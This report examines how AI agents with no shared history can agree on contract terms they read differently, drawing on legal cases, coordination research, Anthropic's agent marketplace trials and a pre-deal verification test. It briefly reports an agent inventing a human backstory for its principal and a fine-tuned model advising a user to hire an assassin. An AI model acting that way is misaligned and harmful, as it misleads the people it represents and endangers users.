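# Mutual misunderstanding between AI agents that share no history of dealing

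## How two sides can agree on the same words and mean different things

A mutual misunderstanding arises when two sides agree to the same words, take them to require different things, and do not know that they differ. Lawyers and scholars of language have long studied this problem among people. It now also concerns AI agents, meaning language models that act for someone over several steps, here by negotiating and agreeing terms. An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for, and its mandate is the set of instructions and limits the principal gives it. Two agents are unacquainted if they have had no earlier exchange, or have no memory of one. Such a pair can finish a negotiation, report success to both principals, and leave a text that means one thing to the buyer and another to the supplier.

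The best-known example among people is *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, an English case of 1864 about a sale of cotton. The seller had agreed to supply 125 bales "to arrive ex 'Peerless' from Bombay", meaning off the ship of that name. The buyers said that two ships called Peerless had sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December, and that they had meant the October ship. The seller offered them cotton from the December ship, they refused it, and he sued.

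The case never reached a jury. The seller's counsel, Milward, demurred, meaning he argued that the buyers' story was no defence even if true. He said any ship called Peerless would do, because the name mattered only if the ship sank, which would end the contract. Chief Baron Pollock disagreed, comparing the sale to one of wine from a particular estate in France or Spain where two estates have the same name. Mellish, for the buyers, then argued that the contract itself didn't show which ship was meant, but that once it emerged that there were two, there was a "latent ambiguity", so the buyers could bring evidence of what each side had meant. If the two sides had meant different ships, he said, there was no *consensus ad idem* (agreement on the same thing) and so no binding contract. The judges stopped him there and gave judgment for the buyers.

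The judges gave no reasons. The case's two best-remembered phrases are counsel's, and no court ever found out what either side had in mind. Commentators have since suspected that the buyer just wanted to get out of a bad bargain, because cotton prices had dropped sharply by the time the December ship came in. Someone with that motive can find a second meaning in the words after the event, and from outside it looks much like an honest misunderstanding. This is one reason to compare what the two sides mean before anyone carries out the agreement.

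A latent ambiguity does not show in the words and appears only when someone applies them to facts. The textbook example is a legacy "to my nephew John" from a man with two nephews of that name. The Peerless contract had the same kind of ambiguity, since no amount of careful reading would have revealed a second ship of that name. Lawyers contrast this with a patent ambiguity, which a careful reader can see in the document itself, such as a bill of exchange for £245 in figures and two hundred pounds in words.

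### Two cases that look similar

In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a firm of London hide merchants offered Hartog, a Belgian furrier, 30,000 Argentine hare skins and wrote the prices per pound when it meant per piece. The written price for winter skins was 10 pence a pound. A skin weighs about a third of a pound, so the offer came to roughly 3 pence a skin. Less than three weeks earlier, the firm had quoted 10 pence a skin. Hartog arranged a resale at 11 pence a pound on the day of the offer, and sued when the firm would not deliver. The judge, Singleton, ruled for the sellers. He found that merchants generally bought and sold such skins by the piece, that all the earlier talks had used prices per piece, and that Hartog must have known there was a mistake.

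The sellers had made a mistake, and the buyer noticed it because of the custom of the trade and the earlier quotations. A buyer new to hare skins, with no previous prices to compare, might easily have taken 10 pence a pound at face value, and neither side would have known that they meant different things.

The deal in *Frederick E. Rose (London) Ld. v. William H. Pim Jnr & Co* (1953) went wrong in another way. An Egyptian house cabled its London associate, Rose, asking for up to 500 tons of "Moroccan horsebeans described here feveroles". Rose's man on the market, Hampson, did not know what feveroles were, so he telephoned Brooks of the firm Pim, whom he had known for some 25 years. Brooks did not know either, made inquiries, and reported that feveroles were just horsebeans. The two firms then contracted for horsebeans. But the English word covers at least three sizes of North African bean,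 and the Egyptians had wanted the medium size, which was worth more than the large *feves* that Pim supplied. Rose asked the courts to write "feveroles" into the contract. The Court of Appeal refused because the firms had orally agreed on horsebeans and had written the same word in the contract.

Only *Raffles* is a case of mutual misunderstanding. In *Hartog* one side knew of the mistake, and in *Rose* the two sides understood each other but shared a false belief about beans. *Raffles* and *Rose* call for different safeguards. If the cotton traders had compared what each took "Peerless" to mean, they would have found the second ship. Hampson and Brooks did compare their understanding, by telephone, and agreed on something untrue. They needed to check with a third person. Lord Justice Denning thought that the Algerian supplier no doubt knew the difference between the beans, but nobody had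 asked him for feveroles. Twenty-five years of acquaintance did not prevent this error, and may have made Brooks's answer easier to accept.

### What normally fills in the meaning

Commercial agreements leave a great deal unsaid, but the parties usually understand each other because something outside the words supplies the rest. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states have enacted in similar versions, names the main sources of this shared understanding. *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (New York State Senate, 2014), which gives the New York text, defines a course of dealing as conduct in previous transactions between the same parties that can fairly be treated as "establishing a common basis of understanding" for their words. If a buyer's last ten orders for "units" all arrived as packs of ten without complaint, "units" in the eleventh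 order means packs of ten, though a stranger could not tell that from the order itself. A usage of trade is a practice with "such regularity of observance" in a place, vocation or trade that its members may expect others to follow it in the present deal too, as selling hare skins by the piece once was. A course of performance is how the parties behave under the current contract when it calls for repeated performance and the other side accepts what it gets, so a one-off purchase has none.

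Psychologists of language reach a similar conclusion. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe common ground as "mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs, and mutual assumptions", and hold that people cannot even begin to coordinate on content without a vast amount of it. An example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows what "mutual" requires. Ken and Maggy plan to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each must expect this, believe that both expect it, and believe that both hold that belief. The encyclopedia entry separates personal common ground, which two people build through shared experiences, from communal common ground, which they have because they belong to the same community, such as dentists or French Canadians. Of the legal categories, a course of dealing corresponds quite well to personal common ground, and a trade usage to communal common ground.

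Common ground is also something people believe they share, and they can be wrong. On the buyers' account of *Raffles*, each side presumably thought they both meant the same ship. People normally catch such errors through grounding, which means establishing that the other side has understood well enough for the purpose at hand, but they have to suspect a misunderstanding before they look for it.

Underneath both trade usage and ordinary word meaning lies convention, in the sense that the philosopher David Lewis gave the term in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) introduces his idea with two people who want to dine together and can go to Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet, at either place, and 0 if they miss each other. Neither restaurant is better. What each should do depends entirely on what the other will do. A convention is a standing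 solution to a recurring problem of this kind. More exactly, a regularity in a population's behaviour is a convention when five things hold and are common knowledge in the population (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on):

1. Everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
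4. Everyone prefers general conformity, provided that all or all but one conform.
5. There is an incompatible alternative for which the same would have been true, had people settled on it.

The last condition is the one that causes misunderstanding here, because it makes conventions arbitrary. Merchants could have priced hare skins by the pound just as well. Nothing about a hare skin reveals which practice is in force, so a newcomer cannot reason it out and has to observe the trade or ask someone. Focal points, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for options that stand out to both players, are a partial exception. "Heads" may be one when two strangers must name the same side of a coin. But an option can stand out to only one player.

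The philosopher Tyler Burge criticized Lewis's definition of convention by imagining an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that they follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists. A trader who has only ever seen "units" used for single items is in much the same position. He will not think to ask what the other side means by the word, because he does not know that it could mean anything else.

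Commerce also meets the condition about shared preferences only in part. A supplier does better if "delivered" means dispatched, and a buyer does better if it means received, although both would rather have one meaning than a dispute. The Stanford entry covers this situation too, using two diners who prefer different restaurants. Meeting is worth 2 to the diner who gets their favourite and 1 to the other, and missing each other is worth nothing to either. If the diners cannot coordinate, there is an equilibrium in which each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. They then meet in only 4/9 of cases, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3, which is less than the 1 either would get by always giving way to the other. The diners find out the same evening that they have missed each other, but parties to a contract may not find out that they meant different things until performance is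 due.

### Agents without a history

An AI agent can enter a negotiation with very little context for interpreting the terms. Its mandate may be as loose as "buy at reasonable terms". A language model works from the text in front of it, so unless the principal supplies records of earlier deals, it starts each negotiation without them. The other side may be an agent from an unknown firm, running on a different model and following instructions that only that firm can see.

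The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry says that chatbots have limited personal common ground with people because they have no biographies, and that the only community they share with English-speaking humans is "English speakers". The second claim seems too strong for models that have learned from a good deal of writing about particular trades. Still, common ground requires both that a model know hare skins sell by the piece and that its counterpart have reason to assume the model will apply that custom.

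There may be no human in the loop to make up for what the agents fail to understand about each other. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, notes in *Agentic...Zombies?* (May 2026) that 49 American states have adopted a statute under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual reviewed the resulting terms. He and Bridget McCormack consider the following scenario very likely in the near future. A firm gives a procurement agent broad authority, and over one weekend the agent completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers. On Monday the firm accepts the goods and pays the invoices as usual. The problem in their scenario is a configuration error that made the agent accept a bad indemnity clause, not a misunderstanding, but an agent that misread a word like "unit" could repeat its mistake just as quickly.

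A month later, Hoffman turned to misunderstanding itself in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents* (June 2026). He argues that when a contract's words are truly ambiguous, a court can often build a meaning from the structure of the deal, the parties' dealings and the customs of the trade. He compares this to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's chain novel, in which each author reads the existing chapters and tries to continue them well. But two agents that close a single deal overnight, on a loose mandate and with no past between them, may leave a court no chapters to continue. Hoffman teaches *Raffles*, which involved two ships named Peerless on the same route, as a "grotesque", or freak case. He suggests that the same problem could become "the ordinary case" among agents, since they would have no shared usage to show which Peerless was meant.

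This is a conjecture, and Hoffman has no measurements to support it. He allows that such cases may be rare and that the comforting picture may hold for 99 deals in 100. One percent of that weekend's 12,000 deals would still be 120. He also allows that markets may come to write terms that machines can read so clearly that nothing is left to dispute. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), he observes that courts have adapted old doctrine to new technology one case at a time. It is still unclear whether they can do so here.

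His suggestion at least raises two testable questions: how often unacquainted agents accept words that they read differently, and how many of those differences a deliberate check could catch before the agents act on the agreement.

### A working definition and a running example

Testing for misunderstanding requires a definition that does not depend on what either side had in mind, because this may be impossible to recover from AI agents. Hoffman points out that when an agent is asked why it agreed, it composes a new answer instead of recalling anything. The definition that follows is this report's own.

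When two sides accept the same words, each side's reading classifies every course of events that could follow as compliant or non-compliant. The agreement is latently ambiguous if the two readings classify at least one course of events differently and neither side knows it.

This definition is narrower than the lawyers' usage. If both cotton traders had meant the October ship, the name "Peerless" would still have fitted two ships, but there would have been no misunderstanding because the traders would have agreed on which deliveries met the contract. By the buyers' account, the two sides' readings differed on whether cotton from the December ship did, and neither side knew. *Hartog* doesn't meet the definition because the buyer knew the readings differed.

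*Rose* fails this test because both firms sorted the goods the same way. The inspectors at Tunis first certified the cargo as "feves", and Rose told the bank not to pay, saying that feves were not equivalent to horsebeans. With both firms' approval, the inspectors changed the word to "horsebeans", and the payment went through. The discrepancy could have revealed the firms' shared mistake, but they treated it as a clerical problem.

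The definition is idealised in two ways. First, nobody can list all of *E*. Second, an agent may have no settled verdict on an event it has never considered, or its verdict may change from one day to the next. Its "reading" is then closer to a tendency than to a function.

Suppose a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent that have never dealt with each other agree on "2,000 units, delivered by Friday, returns within 30 days". A unit may be a single item or a pack of ten, "delivered" may mean dispatched or received, and the 30 days may run from dispatch or from receipt. The agreement therefore has eight possible readings, and if each agent picked one at random, they would match one time in eight. Real agents do not choose at random, so the figure only illustrates how quickly small uncertainties multiply. Suppose the buyer's agent means single items, received by Friday, with returns within 30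 days of receipt, while the supplier's agent means packs of ten, dispatched by Friday, with returns within 30 days of dispatch. The table compares their readings of each term.

| Course of events | Term | Buyer's agent | Supplier's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 packs of ten arrive | units | Non-compliant: ten times too many | Compliant |
| The goods leave on Wednesday and arrive on Thursday | delivered by Friday | Compliant | Compliant |
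| The goods leave on Friday and arrive on Monday | delivered by Friday | Non-compliant: late | Compliant |
| Those goods come back 32 days after dispatch, which is 29 days after receipt | returns within 30 days | Compliant | Non-compliant: late |

A price might have exposed the difference over units, as 3 pence a skin did in *Hartog*, but only to an agent that knew roughly what a single item costs. The other two differences are easier to miss. If the goods leave on Wednesday and arrive on Thursday, both agents will count the delivery as on time, and neither will learn that they disagree about what "delivered" means. If the buyer keeps everything, the difference over returns will not come up. The two firms could trade using these words for months and take the absence of complaints as proof that they understand each other.

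## What two unacquainted agents already share

The buyer's agent and the supplier's agent in the running example have never exchanged a message, but both are language models that learned English from a huge amount of human writing, much of it the same. Whether they interpret "units" or "delivered" differently depends on how much of that writing is relevant to their deal and on what each side has added since.

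### Shared training in place of trade usage

Two agents that have never dealt with each other may still know the same trade usages from their training. This is a good reply to Hoffman's worry that the Peerless problem could become ordinary among agents, which rests on the premise that they have no shared usage. Trade usages leave traces in price lists, standard contracts, manuals, law reports and forum complaints, and a model that has read these knows things a newcomer would take months to pick up. It may know how merchants priced hare skins, for example, because it has read *Hartog*. If both agents learned from overlapping text, each also has some reason to expect the other to know the custom, as a convention requires. On this view, shared training replaces trade usage for every trade at once, and two unacquainted agents have more in common than two unacquainted people.

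Much of this seems right, but the shared tendency has to be very strong to prevent misunderstanding in a contract with several loose terms. Suppose that training makes each agent in the running example choose the customary reading of each of the three loose terms nine times in ten, independently of the other agent. They agree on any one term with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and on all three with probability 0.82³, or about 0.55. If each chooses the customary reading 99 times in 100, the probability of agreeing on all three rises to 0.94. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has published the real ones for commercial terms like these.

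Training text can also contain two different customs for the same thing. A model may have learned that some suppliers count single items and others count packs, but still be unable to tell which kind it is dealing with. Its default reading may be the most common one in its training text rather than the one used in a particular place or trade. A model also can't have learned a trade's custom from text if the members of that trade never wrote it down.

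### Two markets run by Claude agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the nearest thing to a field test, a week-long classifieds market that the company ran in December 2025 among 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's model Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The answers went into a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. The agents then took turns in a Slack channel, where they could post an item, make an offer or close a deal. They had no fixed negotiation protocol and could not go back to their principals for approval. They listed over 500 items and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the principals then met and handed over the goods.

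This is better evidence than a simulation because the goods actually changed hands. If a seller's agent and a buyer's agent had meant different bicycles, somebody would probably have noticed at the handover. Anthropic mentions no dispute of this kind in its account, and participants said they were broadly satisfied. So agents can reach workable agreements in free text, at least about used household goods.

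Anthropic did not measure misunderstanding between agents, and the market left little room for it. One listing, for example, specified exactly 19 ping-pong balls. Buyer and seller worked in the same office, so hardly anyone needed to settle what "delivered" meant or when a return period began. The sums were also small (the median price was $12), and a buyer may well not complain to a colleague about a scratch on a $12 lamp. In the market that counted, every agent ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest.

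The company also ran three parallel markets whose deals nobody carried out, so 596 of the 782 deals across all four markets never led to a handover. In two of the three, each participant had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. These mixed markets measured bargaining strength. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Yet participants rated both models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 means even-handed. If people overlook a disadvantage that is visible in the prices, their satisfaction is weak evidence that two agents read a term alike.

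In September, Anthropic published a sequel, *Project Swap* (2026). Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared their rankings with their agents'. On average, the two rankings matched on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45, where guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which is fair, but the agents were still far from knowing what people wanted. The agents traded well, but the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their principals. The 61% therefore measures the gap between an agent and the person it acts for, not the gap between two agents.

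### Where shared training runs out

A buyer in a real market cannot count on meeting a copy of its own model. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, argue that ordinary language is a poor medium between any two models. They treat a model's internal state as a point in a high-dimensional space, and speaking as a function that turns the point into a string of words. Many different states produce the same string, so the listener cannot invert the function and will almost never reconstruct the speaker's exact state. They argue that these errors accumulate over many turns.

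The loss of information when agents put their internal states into words does not by itself show that they will misunderstand a contract. People also compress their thoughts into words, and they often understand each other anyway. An agreement requires both parties to sort events in the same way, but not to have the same internal states. Two agents could represent "delivered by Friday" quite differently and still both count a Monday arrival as late. The lost information matters when it changes whether an event counts as compliant.

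Zhou and colleagues also cite a finding that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two closely related OpenAI models, drew the boundaries of meaning in different places and behaved differently under matching prompts. This suggests that common ancestry doesn't guarantee a shared understanding of terms. Both models are now several generations old, however, and the finding doesn't show how often today's models would interpret a commercial term differently.

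Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, can make two agents that began as the same model behave differently. If a wholesaler fine-tunes its agent on an order history in which "unit" always meant a pack, the agent may read the word that way everywhere. The effects can also spread well beyond the subject of the data. Researchers who fine-tuned a model to write insecure code found that it also advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin. A firm therefore can't identify everything its fine-tuning changed by looking only at the training data.

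A private mandate is the easiest way to create a difference between two agents, because one line is enough. If the supplier's system prompt contains "our stock system counts in packs of ten", two copies of one model will read "2,000 units" differently, and neither can see the other's prompt. In both markets, the choice of model affected results more than the instructions did. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to its prices once Anthropic had allowed for higher asking prices. But those results concern how well the agents bargained, whereas a line that defines a term changes what an agent will count as fulfilling the deal.

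### Agents that agree when their principals would not

Any deal between two agents involves four readings, one by each agent and one by each principal. Even if the agents agree with each other, their principals might not agree with the result.

One Project Deal participant ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The two agents apparently understood each other completely about which snowboard was for sale and at what price, but the buyer's agent didn't know enough about the buyer. In another exchange, about a day out with an employee's dog, an agent excused its slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place, and mentioned a chair. Anthropic suspects that Claude had slipped into playing a human on the internet. The outing went ahead happily, but in a supply contract, both agents could come to treat an invented detail about a principal's warehouse as part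 of the deal, without either principal having heard of it.

Copies of one model can share a misreading. In the earlier example with three loose terms, each agent still finds the customary reading of a term nine times in ten, but now both firms hold that reading. If the agents run on unrelated models that err independently, they agree on all three terms in about 55% of deals, and in 96% of those deals they also match their principals (0.81³ divided by 0.82³). If they are copies that always err together, they agree in every deal but match their principals in only 73% of them (0.9³). In the other 27%, both agents make the same mistake, so comparing their readings would not reveal it.

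Real models fall between these two cases, since their training text overlaps and their errors presumably do too. The arithmetic still shows a problem with the argument from shared training, because agents that are more alike agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence about anyone else. Two copies that compare notes need an outside check, as Hampson and Brooks did over their beans, and the obvious people to ask are the principals.

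### Learners that begin without a language

All of this assumes that the agents share a language. An older line of research, on emergent communication, studies small learning programs that start without one and develop their own signals as they play. This separates the effects of inherited language from those of practice with a partner.

Early negotiation research began with English. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 dialogues in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls. Each player had private values for the items. When one of them declared a deal, each separately recorded who would get what. If the records conflicted, both scored zero, so the rules directly penalized misunderstanding. The players recorded the same deal in 80.1% of dialogues. The other fifth includes talks that ended without agreement, so it is only an upper bound on the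 rate of misunderstanding.

Lewis and colleagues then trained small neural networks on the dialogues and let them practise for points. The strongest version reached a matching deal in 94.4% of its talks with a simpler network, but in only 57.2% of its talks with people. Hard bargaining may explain part of that gap. When both networks in a pair kept learning, their language drifted away from human English. Points depended on the deal, so the two could drift together without losing any. To prevent this, the researchers had to stop one partner from learning and keep mixing human dialogues into the other's training.

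A year later, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, removed English. Their learners had two channels. One carried proposals for dividing the goods, and the rules of the game fixed what each proposal meant. The other carried arbitrary symbols that had no meaning at the start and no direct effect on the outcome, which economists call cheap talk. Learners that cared only about their own reward negotiated fairly through proposals but never managed to use the symbols effectively. Learners that also valued their partner's reward learned to use them. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, notes that this fits older game theory results on cheap talk between parties with diverging interests. A buyer and a supplier have partly opposed interests, so they probably need words that already mean something to both,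 rather than a vocabulary they invent as they haggle.

### Why private codes fail with strangers

A code that two learners develop while practising together can work perfectly between them and fail with anyone else. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game about levers to show why. "Zero-shot coordination" means working well with a new partner on the first attempt, with no chance to adapt.

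Two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same one, they score 1 point for any of the first nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A learner trained by self-play, which means practising with a copy of itself, settles on one of the nine and scores 1 with its copy. Another learner, trained separately in the same way, also settles on one of the nine, but not necessarily the same one. When the two meet, they have a one in nine chance of matching, so their expected score is about 0.11. They would do far better by both choosing the tenth lever, which they could each pick out because it is the only one with a different score.

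Other-Play is a training method that leads learners to choose the 0.9-point lever. It uses the symmetries of a game, which are the ways of relabelling its parts that leave every payoff unchanged. Swapping two of the 1-point levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9-point lever is not. During practice each copy plays under its own random relabelling, so a plan like "take the third lever" stops working. Self-play looks for the strategies π₁ and π₂ that maximise the expected score *J*(π₁, π₂), while Other-Play maximises the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all the symmetries φ. This prepares each player for a partner who chooses differently among equivalent options. If the players share no labels for their options, Other-Play is the best method to use with a partner who also uses it. In the card game Hanabi, where players see their partner's cards but not their own, learners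 trained with Other-Play scored higher with independently trained partners than self-play learners did.

The phrase "2,000 units" resembles a 1-point lever because it is short and works perfectly between two firms that happen to use "units" the same way. "2,000 single items" is a little clumsier but works between strangers.

Later work found gaps in the method. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes robots that learn by self-play to swerve left or right when they meet, and so crash half the time with robots from other training runs. It also shows that Other-Play can leave several equally good strategies, so the players need a tie-breaking rule that both apply consistently. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that learners built to avoid special conventions fail with partners who use them. An agent that always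 writes "single items", for example, must still deal with a supplier whose price list is in "units".

Sometimes nothing in the game sets one option apart. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (October 2026), two separately trained learners must pick the same card without talking. Other-Play, which trains agents to avoid arbitrary habits, gives them nothing to coordinate on. The paper's method lets each learner read where the other is directing its attention, and they converge on a card. Avoiding arbitrary habits may therefore not be enough, and partners may also need a signal that both can pick up during the game.

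Language models have an easier task than any of these learners. Focal points usually depend on labels that have meaning because of a shared past, which Hu and colleagues deliberately exclude. Two language models share a whole vocabulary of such labels, and they can also ask each other questions. But they may have no sign that a question is needed. The most relevant experiment on this problem involved learners that seemed to be doing everything right.

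### Success without a shared reading

Researchers usually take successful coordination as evidence that two parties understand each other. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues tested that assumption in *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) with a signalling game like those in David Lewis's work on convention.

Two learners in separate rooms take turns as sender and receiver. The sender sees a red or green light and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and either opens or closes a switch. One action is right for each colour, but neither learner knows which. Both receive +1 if the receiver chooses the right action and −1 if not. The sender never sees which action the receiver takes.

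Each learner keeps two running scores for every signal. One records the reward the learner got from sending the signal under each colour, and the other records the reward it got from taking each action after receiving the signal. Learners become more likely to send signals that have brought high rewards. They also try things at random, at a rate that falls from 20% to zero over the first 5,000 rounds.

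Suppose the right actions are to open on red and close on green, and learners A and B have settled on two signals, "ka" and "bo". The table lists every round they can play.

| Sender | Light | Signal | Receiver's action | Reward | What the sender would do on receiving that signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red | ka | B opens | +1 | Close |
| A | Green | bo | B closes | +1 | Open |
| B | Red | bo | A opens | +1 | Close |
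| B | Green | ka | A closes | +1 | Open |

Every round succeeds. But A sends "ka" for red and closes the switch on receiving it, while B sends "ka" for green and opens the switch on receiving it. If A assumed that B acts on "ka" as A would, A would conclude that closing the switch is right on red, which is false. B would reach the same false conclusion if it made the same assumption about A. They would then share a mistaken belief about the world, as the two bean traders did, in addition to misunderstanding each other.

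Now a third learner, C, joins. C should open the switch when A sends "ka" but close it when B does. C's scores do not record who sent a signal, so whichever action it attaches to "ka" will be wrong with one of them. C has the same problem when it sends. If it sends "ka" for red, B correctly opens the switch but A wrongly closes it. Any consistent use of the two signals makes C fail in half of its rounds with A and B, who have had a perfect record with each other until now.

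Kondylidis and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times. In each run, the learners had 10,000 rounds to settle on signals and another 10,000 after changing partners. Alignment in the next table measures how similarly the learners interpreted signals, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Learners in the first phase | Reward | Alignment | Change | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.00 | 0.48 | A third joins | 0.80 |
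| Three, all pairs meeting | 0.99 | 0.98 | A fourth joins | 0.99 |
| Three, with one pair kept apart | 0.99 | 0.68 | That pair may now meet | 0.71 |

Pairs of learners earned full reward whether or not they understood each other. In about 40% of the two-learner runs, the receiver nearly always did what the sender would have done, and in another 40% it almost never did. When a newcomer joined, agents in the runs that had begun with a shared interpretation coped, while results in the other runs were scattered around chance.

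Here send(A) maps each signal to the action it calls for when A sends it, and receive(A) maps each signal to the action A takes on receiving it. With two learners, success requires send(A) = receive(B) and send(B) = receive(A). These equations share no terms, so the code A uses to signal B can differ from the code B uses to signal A. If a third learner, C, plays with both, send(A) must equal both receive(B) and receive(C), and send(B) must equal both receive(A) and receive(C). Then send(A) = send(B), because both equal receive(C). The same reasoning for the other pairs makes all six codes equal.

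If A and B both play with C but never with each other, the link is missing again. A and B then use signals the same way as each other, but in half the runs they both use them the opposite way to C. On average, two-thirds of the pairs should be aligned, which is very close to the measured 0.68. When A and B meet in a run where they differ from C, they fail because they are alike, since each sends in one code and listens in the other.

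According to the paper, a shared interpretation is guaranteed when there are at least three learners and each can interact with every other. Having enough learners is not sufficient, because when the researchers divided four learners into two groups and allowed play only between the groups, about half the runs still produced successful misunderstandings. The conditions also held with unequal rewards and with three colours and three actions. In a larger population, three learners that succeed with each other in every situation can serve as a test team. Any newcomer that succeeds with one of them as both sender and receiver must share their code, because that team member uses the same code to send and receive.

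### How much carries over to language models

The fifty-fifty split between understanding and misunderstanding doesn't carry over to language models, because they start with a very large vocabulary and these learners start with none. The mirror-image codes also depend on separate scores for sending and receiving. A language model reads and writes with the same network, so if it writes "delivered" to mean received, it will probably read the word that way too. A mandate could still cause an agent to write a word in one sense and read it in another. If a supplier instructs its agent to quote in packs but says nothing about incoming orders, the agent might write "units" for packs and read the buyer's "units" as single items.

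The failure with newcomers may be milder too. An agent with a memory could record that one customer counts in packs and another in single items, which the learners could not do. Firms also see more than a reward, because they can count what arrives at a warehouse. But each firm sees only part of what happens, rather like the learners in their separate rooms. The supplier knows when the goods left but may not know when they arrived unless somebody tells it. Kondylidis and colleagues leave misalignment between people and language models to future studies, so for now extending the findings to commercial agents is an argument by analogy.

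The part of the analogy that holds does not depend on how the learners work. A successful outcome is evidence of a shared reading only if a different reading would have changed the outcome. In the running example, the two firms would learn more from a single order that leaves on Friday than from any number that leave on Wednesday.

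## Testing whether both agents use a term alike before they deal

Two firms can check in advance whether their agents read "delivered" the same way, instead of finding out from a real order. They can describe to both agents an order that leaves on Friday and arrives on Monday, and ask each one whether it meets the deadline. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) turns this check into a test with a statistical guarantee. Both agents judge the same events, and they rely on a term in important messages only if they rarely contradict each other about it.

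Asking each agent to define the term would be quicker, but correct definitions are weak evidence that both use it alike. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), seven models defined 32 concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but then often failed to apply them to cases. Newer models may do better, but a fair definition of "delivered", such as "brought to the customer", still doesn't settle whether goods left with a neighbour count.

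### Quine's rabbit

The idea goes back to the philosopher W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960), which imagines a linguist among people whose language is unrelated to any the linguist knows. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", and checks by asking "gavagai?" in various situations and noting whether speakers assent or dissent. The stimulations that would prompt assent are the sentence's affirmative stimulus meaning, and those that would prompt dissent are its negative stimulus meaning. Quine wanted evidence about language to come from "out where observers can jointly observe it", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*. This approach suits AI agents because neither firm can inspect what the other's agent means by a term, but both can see whether the agent accepts the term in a given case.

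Schoenegger and colleagues replace stimulations with public events and let an agent answer "neutral". An agent's stimulus meaning for a contract term is then very close to its reading of that term, with a third category for events it cannot decide.

Quine thought that assent and dissent do not fully determine what a word refers to. A speaker who used "gavagai" for undetached parts of rabbits would assent in exactly the same situations as one who used it for whole rabbits. The word "units" has the same problem. Shown a pallet of packs, an agent that counts packs and an agent that counts single items will both agree that there are units on it, and will differ only over how many. The firms should therefore test "2,000 units" as a whole phrase, on events that give the number of packs and the number of items in each.

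### The procedure

1. The two sides choose the terms to test and a set of events for each. Every event has a public identifier, so that an outsider can look up exactly what the agents judged.
2. Each agent gives a verdict on whether the term applies to each event: assent, dissent or neutral.
3. A public ledger records the agent, the event, the term and the verdict. Nobody can alter an entry afterwards, so a third party can redo the calculation.
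4. For each term, the procedure counts the comparisons, *k*, which are the events on which both agents took a side. It also counts the contradictions, *c*, where one assented and the other dissented.
5. From *c* and *k* it calculates an upper bound on the true rate of contradiction.
6. It calculates coverage, which is *k* divided by the number of events on which at least one agent took a side.
7. The term passes if the bound is within a chosen tolerance and coverage reaches a chosen floor. The terms that pass form the certified core.

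The agents then use only the certified core for decisions that depend on their agreeing. They can still use other words to explore options or when the stakes are low.

The table applies this to "delivered by Friday", which the buyer's agent takes to mean received by then and the supplier's agent takes to mean dispatched by then.

| Event | Buyer's agent | Supplier's agent | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|---|
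| Leaves Wednesday, arrives Thursday | Assent | Assent | Comparison |
| Leaves Friday, arrives Monday | Dissent | Assent | Comparison and contradiction |
| Leaves the following Monday, arrives Tuesday | Dissent | Dissent | Comparison |
| Leaves Thursday, driver leaves it with a neighbour on Friday | Neutral | Assent | Lowers coverage |
| Buyer cancels before dispatch | Neutral | Neutral | None |

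These five events give three comparisons, one contradiction and coverage of 3/4.

The coverage floor stops two agents from certifying a term that one of them rarely applies, but it can be a weak safeguard. Schoenegger and colleagues set it at 10% in their simulations, so a term could pass even if one agent took a side and the other stayed neutral on nine events in ten. If the supplier's agent answered "neutral" whenever goods left on time but arrived late, the ledger would contain no contradiction.

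### How many events it takes

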